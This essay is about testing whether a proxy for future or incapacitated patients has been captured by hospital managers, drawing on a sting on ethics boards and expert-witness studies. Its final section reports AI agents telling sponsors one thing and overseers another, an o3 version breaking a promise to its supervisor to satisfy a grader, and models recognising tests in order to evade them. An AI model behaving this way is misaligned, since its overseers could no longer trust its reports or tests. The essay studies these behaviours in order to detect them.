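Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that the US Government Accountability Office had run a test like this on three private ethics boards. Such boards protect future volunteers, who have no say in a study's design. The office asked them to approve human trials of a fictitious device for women recovering from surgery. Two boards found the plan unsafe, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third thought the device "probably very safe" and approved the trial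 7–0. It had believed a false statement that the regulator had already cleared the device, though a quick online search would have exposed the error.

All three boards received the same plan, so the two refusals show that a careful reader could spot the danger, but not why the third board approved it. That board advertised fast reviews and may have been lenient to attract business, or its members may have barely read the plan. A second dangerous plan, from a company whose business the board had no reason to want, might have shown which explanation was right.

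### Two sets of planted proposals

The panel should therefore plant two sets of proposals that harm future patients equally. The managers gain from every proposal in the first set and have nothing at stake in the second. A faithful member will object to both sets. A member whom the managers have captured will object only to the second, and an absent member will object to neither.

Each set has five proposals, and an attentive member has a 60% chance of noticing each harm, so she is expected to raise 5 × 0.6 = 3 objections on average in any set where she is willing to object.

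| Member | Objections when managers are indifferent | Objections when managers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3 | 3 |
| Captured by the managers | 3 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 |

A faithful member has only a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of missing all five proposals in a set. If she objects at least once where the managers are indifferent and never where they gain, that result is about 98 times as likely from a captured member as from a faithful one (1 ÷ 0.4⁵). If she objects to none of the ten, that result is about 98 times as likely from an absent member as from a captured one. An auditor who thought capture and absence equally likely after reading the log could now be 99% sure she was absent.

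These figures get much worse if the harms are hard to see.

| Chance of noticing each harm | Chance of missing all five | Proposals per set needed to cut that to about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 13 |
| 10% | 59% | 44 |

The panel can estimate the chance of noticing by trying the proposals on people with similar training and no ties to the hospital.

Capture can also be partial. A member who gives way to the managers half the time would have a 30% chance of objecting to each proposal that benefits them, and an 83% chance of objecting to at least one of the five. Five proposals are enough to catch a member who always gives way, but catching one who gives way half the time would take a longer test that compares the number of objections in each set.

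#### Making the sets comparable

If the harms are subtler in the set where the managers gain, a faithful member will look captured. The safest way to avoid this is to write each proposal in two versions and toss a coin to decide which one the member sees. For example, a proposal might be to stop following up patients with rare conditions. In one version, this would spare the managers from publishing an embarrassing result. In the other, a regional authority publishes the results, so the managers don't care whether the proposal passes.

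The managers' gain from a test proposal should have no value to patients. If a proposal frees nursing hours, an honest member might stay silent because she thinks the wards need those hours more, and her silence would look like capture. The panel should also include harmless proposals that help the managers, because otherwise a member who opposes everything the managers want would pass the two-part test without considering patients.

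A discouraged member is harder to distinguish from a captured one. If she has learned that the managers always win when they care about a proposal, she may object only to proposals they don't care about, and she will also score 3 and 0. The panel could accept confidential objections from her, which a discouraged member might submit but a captured one would have little reason to.

### When the capturing party is unknown

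The test only detects capture by a party the panel has thought of. If the member hopes for a job with the company that supplies the ranking system, she may object freely to proposals that benefit the managers and score 3 and 3. The panel could write a separate set of proposals for each suspect, such as the managers, the supplier, the senior doctors and the charity that helped to choose her. With four sets, a faithful member has about a 4% chance of missing every harm in at least one of them, so the panel should retest her after a single bad result before accusing her.

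A hidden capturing party might gain from the proposals meant to leave everyone indifferent. The member would then stay silent on both sets of proposals and look absent. Her attendance record might correct that mistake, or she might reveal it by unexpectedly opposing a harmless proposal. The panel could then ask who would have lost from that proposal.

### The costs of deceiving a committee

A member who recognises a planted proposal has a good reason to object to it, whomever she serves. Planted proposals should therefore be rare and arrive through the usual channels. When the managers write most of the real proposals, this means involving a manager, who could warn her. It would be safer to have a doctor on the committee submit them.

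Planted cases can also hurt people. The board that approved the fake device was Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009) reports the company's complaint that the investigators had forged a medical licence, and that because of the affair it had lost over $100,000 and at least five people had lost their jobs. Its chief executive thought Congress should have called a conference of industry leaders instead. Koustas (2009), in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, reports that the regulator found violations in Coast's approval of the study, and that the company agreed to stop reviewing new studies.

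A conference probably would not have revealed that a board would unanimously approve a dangerous trial, and some of Coast's losses came from its own failure. But the staff who lost their jobs may have had nothing to do with the vote. A hospital can reduce such harm by telling members when they are appointed that the panel will occasionally plant test proposals. The panel should withdraw each one right after the vote, before anyone acts on it, and should respond to a first failure with further checks.

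Nobody should test the stroke patient's sister by giving her a false prognosis, because she hasn't consented and it would distress her. Professional guardians and advocates who consent could instead work through invented case files as part of their training.

### Checks that need no deception

#### A second proxy with a different appointer

The hospital could ask a patients' charity to name a second reviewer for the same proposals. If the official member and the charity's reviewer keep disagreeing on proposals that matter to the managers, the panel knows which decisions to examine. Their agreement is less informative if both depend on the managers for data.

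Experiments on expert witnesses show that who appoints them can affect their judgement. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were paid to assess the same offenders, some believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, those who believed they were working for the prosecution judged the offenders more dangerous, especially on the more subjective of two rating scales.

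Court records also show that experts tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such records can't show whether lawyers choose experts who already agree with them or the work changes the experts' views. In the experiment, experts' belief that they worked for one side was enough to shift their ratings.

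The bias may not show in the final verdict. In Otzipka and Volbert (2026), *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany judged whether a child's account of abuse was credible. Researchers had randomly told them they were working for the defence, the side supporting the prosecution, or the court. Their credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's account than those on the prosecution's side did. Half had filled in a table comparing every piece of evidence with every explanation, which made no significant difference.

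The participants only played the role of experts and earned a voucher worth a few euros, so the study provides little evidence about people whose careers depend on a client. It still suggests that the panel should compare the facts the two reviewers mention as well as their votes.

#### Replacing the proxy on the same file

The panel can also give old proposals to new readers, with the outcomes removed to prevent hindsight. Some should be people the managers would have chosen, and others people the charity would have chosen. If the charity's readers object to ten proposals that the member let pass and the managers' readers object to none, the way of choosing the member is probably at fault, and replacing her with another of the managers' candidates won't help. If both groups object to those ten, the panel should look instead at the member herself.

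Even that wouldn't prove capture. The readers know someone is checking their work, and they don't have to face the managers next month. They might also have let the proposals pass in her seat.

#### Whether objections change anything

The panel could compare each proposal before and after the member's objection. If her objections never lead to a safeguard, she may be a faithful member whom everyone ignores, or a captured one making token objections. The two-part test helps distinguish these cases. A member who scores 3 on both parts but changes nothing needs stronger powers, and replacing her would help the hospital little.

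#### Asking patients who recover

If the stroke patient regains capacity, she can say whether her sister chose as she would have wanted. One patient's answer can't show whether a surrogate was captured or made an honest mistake, but a pattern across many patients might. Suppose patients with professional guardians say they left hospital too early more often when beds were short. The shortage may have made doctors hurry everyone out. But if patients whose relatives decided for them report no such increase, the guardians' ties to the hospital become a more likely explanation.

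The panel would still hear nothing from patients who died, and recovery may have changed the survivors' views.

| Check | For incapacitated patients | For future patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part test | Only with professionals who consent, on invented files | Yes |
| Second proxy | Yes, if another person knows the patient | Yes |
| Replacement on the same file | Partly, because a stranger lacks the family's knowledge | Yes |
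| Effect of objections | Yes | Yes, for the decision itself |
| Asking the represented party | Only those who recover | Only after they arrive |

The hospital can ask the patients of 2028 about a decision made today in time to change it, but by the time it can ask the patients of 2055, the member will have left and some of the harm will be permanent.

### Testing an AI proxy

An AI agent is easier to test than a person in one respect, because the hospital can clear its memory and show it the same proposal many times, changing only who benefits. Researchers have recently tried three other methods relevant to capture, but not on an agent that represents future patients.

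#### Public and confidential answers

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents discussing a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a scientific paper. One agent in each pair sometimes had a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant. In each of five rounds, the agents gave a public answer and a confidential one that the other agent never saw. The study covered ten models and 750 discussions.

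The targeted agent's public and confidential positions differed 2.8% of the time without added pressure and 39.9% of the time when it had a reason to please the other agent. When the agent instead received extra background supporting its own role, they differed 0.5% of the time, so longer instructions alone don't explain the increase. The models varied widely, from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one discussion, an agent said confidentially that it had publicly supported a promotion partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence was insufficient.

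A hospital could ask its agent for one answer to the committee and another that only the panel will read. If the agent opposes dropping the yearly check when it answers the panel but not when it answers the committee, the managers' presence is affecting what it says, which is a serious fault in a proxy.

Matching answers are less reassuring. An agent may approve the proposal in both answers because the managers wrote its instructions to favour themselves, or because it failed to notice the harm. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also warn that the confidential answer doesn't reveal what a model believes. In much human writing, people speak more frankly in private, and a model may be imitating that.

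#### A record of changes in position

The Belief Engine, which Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Belief Engine*, keeps an agent's position outside the language model. It breaks each incoming message into arguments, rates their strength from 0 to 1, and stores them. It then calculates the position from the stored arguments and tells the model to write a reply that fits. Each argument adds to or subtracts from a total, L, by

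ln(1 + strength × weight),

and the position is 2 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᴸ) − 1, which runs from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). One weight applies to the arguments the agent starts with, and another to those it hears later.

Suppose the agent for future patients starts with one argument for the yearly check, with a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 0.7. The agent's position is 0.22. The managers then make an argument against the check, with a strength of 0.6 and a weight of 0.4, and the position falls to 0.11. An auditor can see which argument caused the fall and ask whether it deserved its rating. The hospital could also resubmit the argument under a nurse's name and see whether the rating changes.

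Yang and colleagues tested the calculation on records of 2,495 people whose opinions researchers had measured before and after online discussions. Its typical error in reconstructing their final opinions was 0.466 on a scale from −1 to +1, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. It did much better for people who moved in the direction of the arguments they had received, but the researchers selected that group after seeing everyone's final opinions. Another 400 people moved against the arguments. It may therefore be ordinary for a human member to change her position without a recorded reason, and the panel shouldn't take such a change as proof of capture.

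The record shows how the rule changed the position, but not what the model would have concluded without the rule. The managers could still influence the result by choosing the weights or the program that rates arguments, but an auditor could at least find those choices. The auditor would find no trace of arguments that the program failed to extract.

#### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the three to a test for capture. In one common form of training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. It may learn to do what its users and developers want, or only what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what they want, the model's behaviour looks the same either way.

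The researchers therefore made the interests conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

gap = (how often the first copy uses a style when the grader prefers it) − (how often the second copy uses that style when the users prefer it).

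A positive gap means the model's output favors the grader's preferences over the users'. Documents describing only the grader's preferences wouldn't be enough, because a model that learned those preferences might attribute them to users too.

Another test measured honesty in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. When documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence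 that the grader's preferences had more influence on the later version.

To adapt this for a hospital, developers could use a choice that matters little in itself, such as whether to check the rankings in spring or autumn. One copy of the agent would learn that the managers want spring and that autumn is better for future patients. The other copy would learn the reverse. A captured agent would follow the managers both times and have a gap near +100 points. A faithful agent would follow the patients' interests and have a gap near −100. An agent that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

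A gap near zero could also mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), acknowledges this problem. It also acknowledges that a party left out of the comparison may have more influence than those included, which is a problem for the two-part test too. The researchers checked their method on three models that they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leaders respectively. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training, but a hospital using the method might wrongly accuse a loyal agent.

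The hospital would also need permission to retrain copies of the model, which its supplier may refuse. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggests the method might help check for "secret loyalties", but says the team hadn't explored such uses much.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests become less reliable if an agent can tell when someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

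A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or behave differently because of it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on models' answers. It also describes models that behave as they would in a test without mentioning one, so reading an agent's reasoning isn't a sufficient check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model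 appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A captured agent might recognise half of the planted proposals and treat those as a faithful agent would. It would then have an 83% chance of objecting to at least one of the five proposals that benefit the managers, the same as the member who gives way half the time. If it did object, a panel that expected a captured agent to stay completely silent would miss the capture.

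Højmark and colleagues avoid some of this by putting the conflict into the model's training instead of its instructions. When they stated the grader's wishes in the instructions, some models treated the conflict as a trap and sided with the users. A model might still come to suspect the training documents.

Before relying on planted proposals, the panel could mix them with real ones and ask a separate copy of the agent to pick out the fakes. If the copy does no better than chance, that suggests the agent can't tell them apart, although Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly. The panel could also take real proposals that the agent has already considered, change only who gains, and have the agent answer again.

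A bad agent that recognises a test usually looks better than it is, so a failed test deserves more weight than a passed one. But a faithful agent might also fail a test by staying silent, because it has realised that the proposal is fake and no patient will suffer. The panel should tell the agent to treat every proposal as real, and check any failure against its answers to real proposals before replacing the agent.
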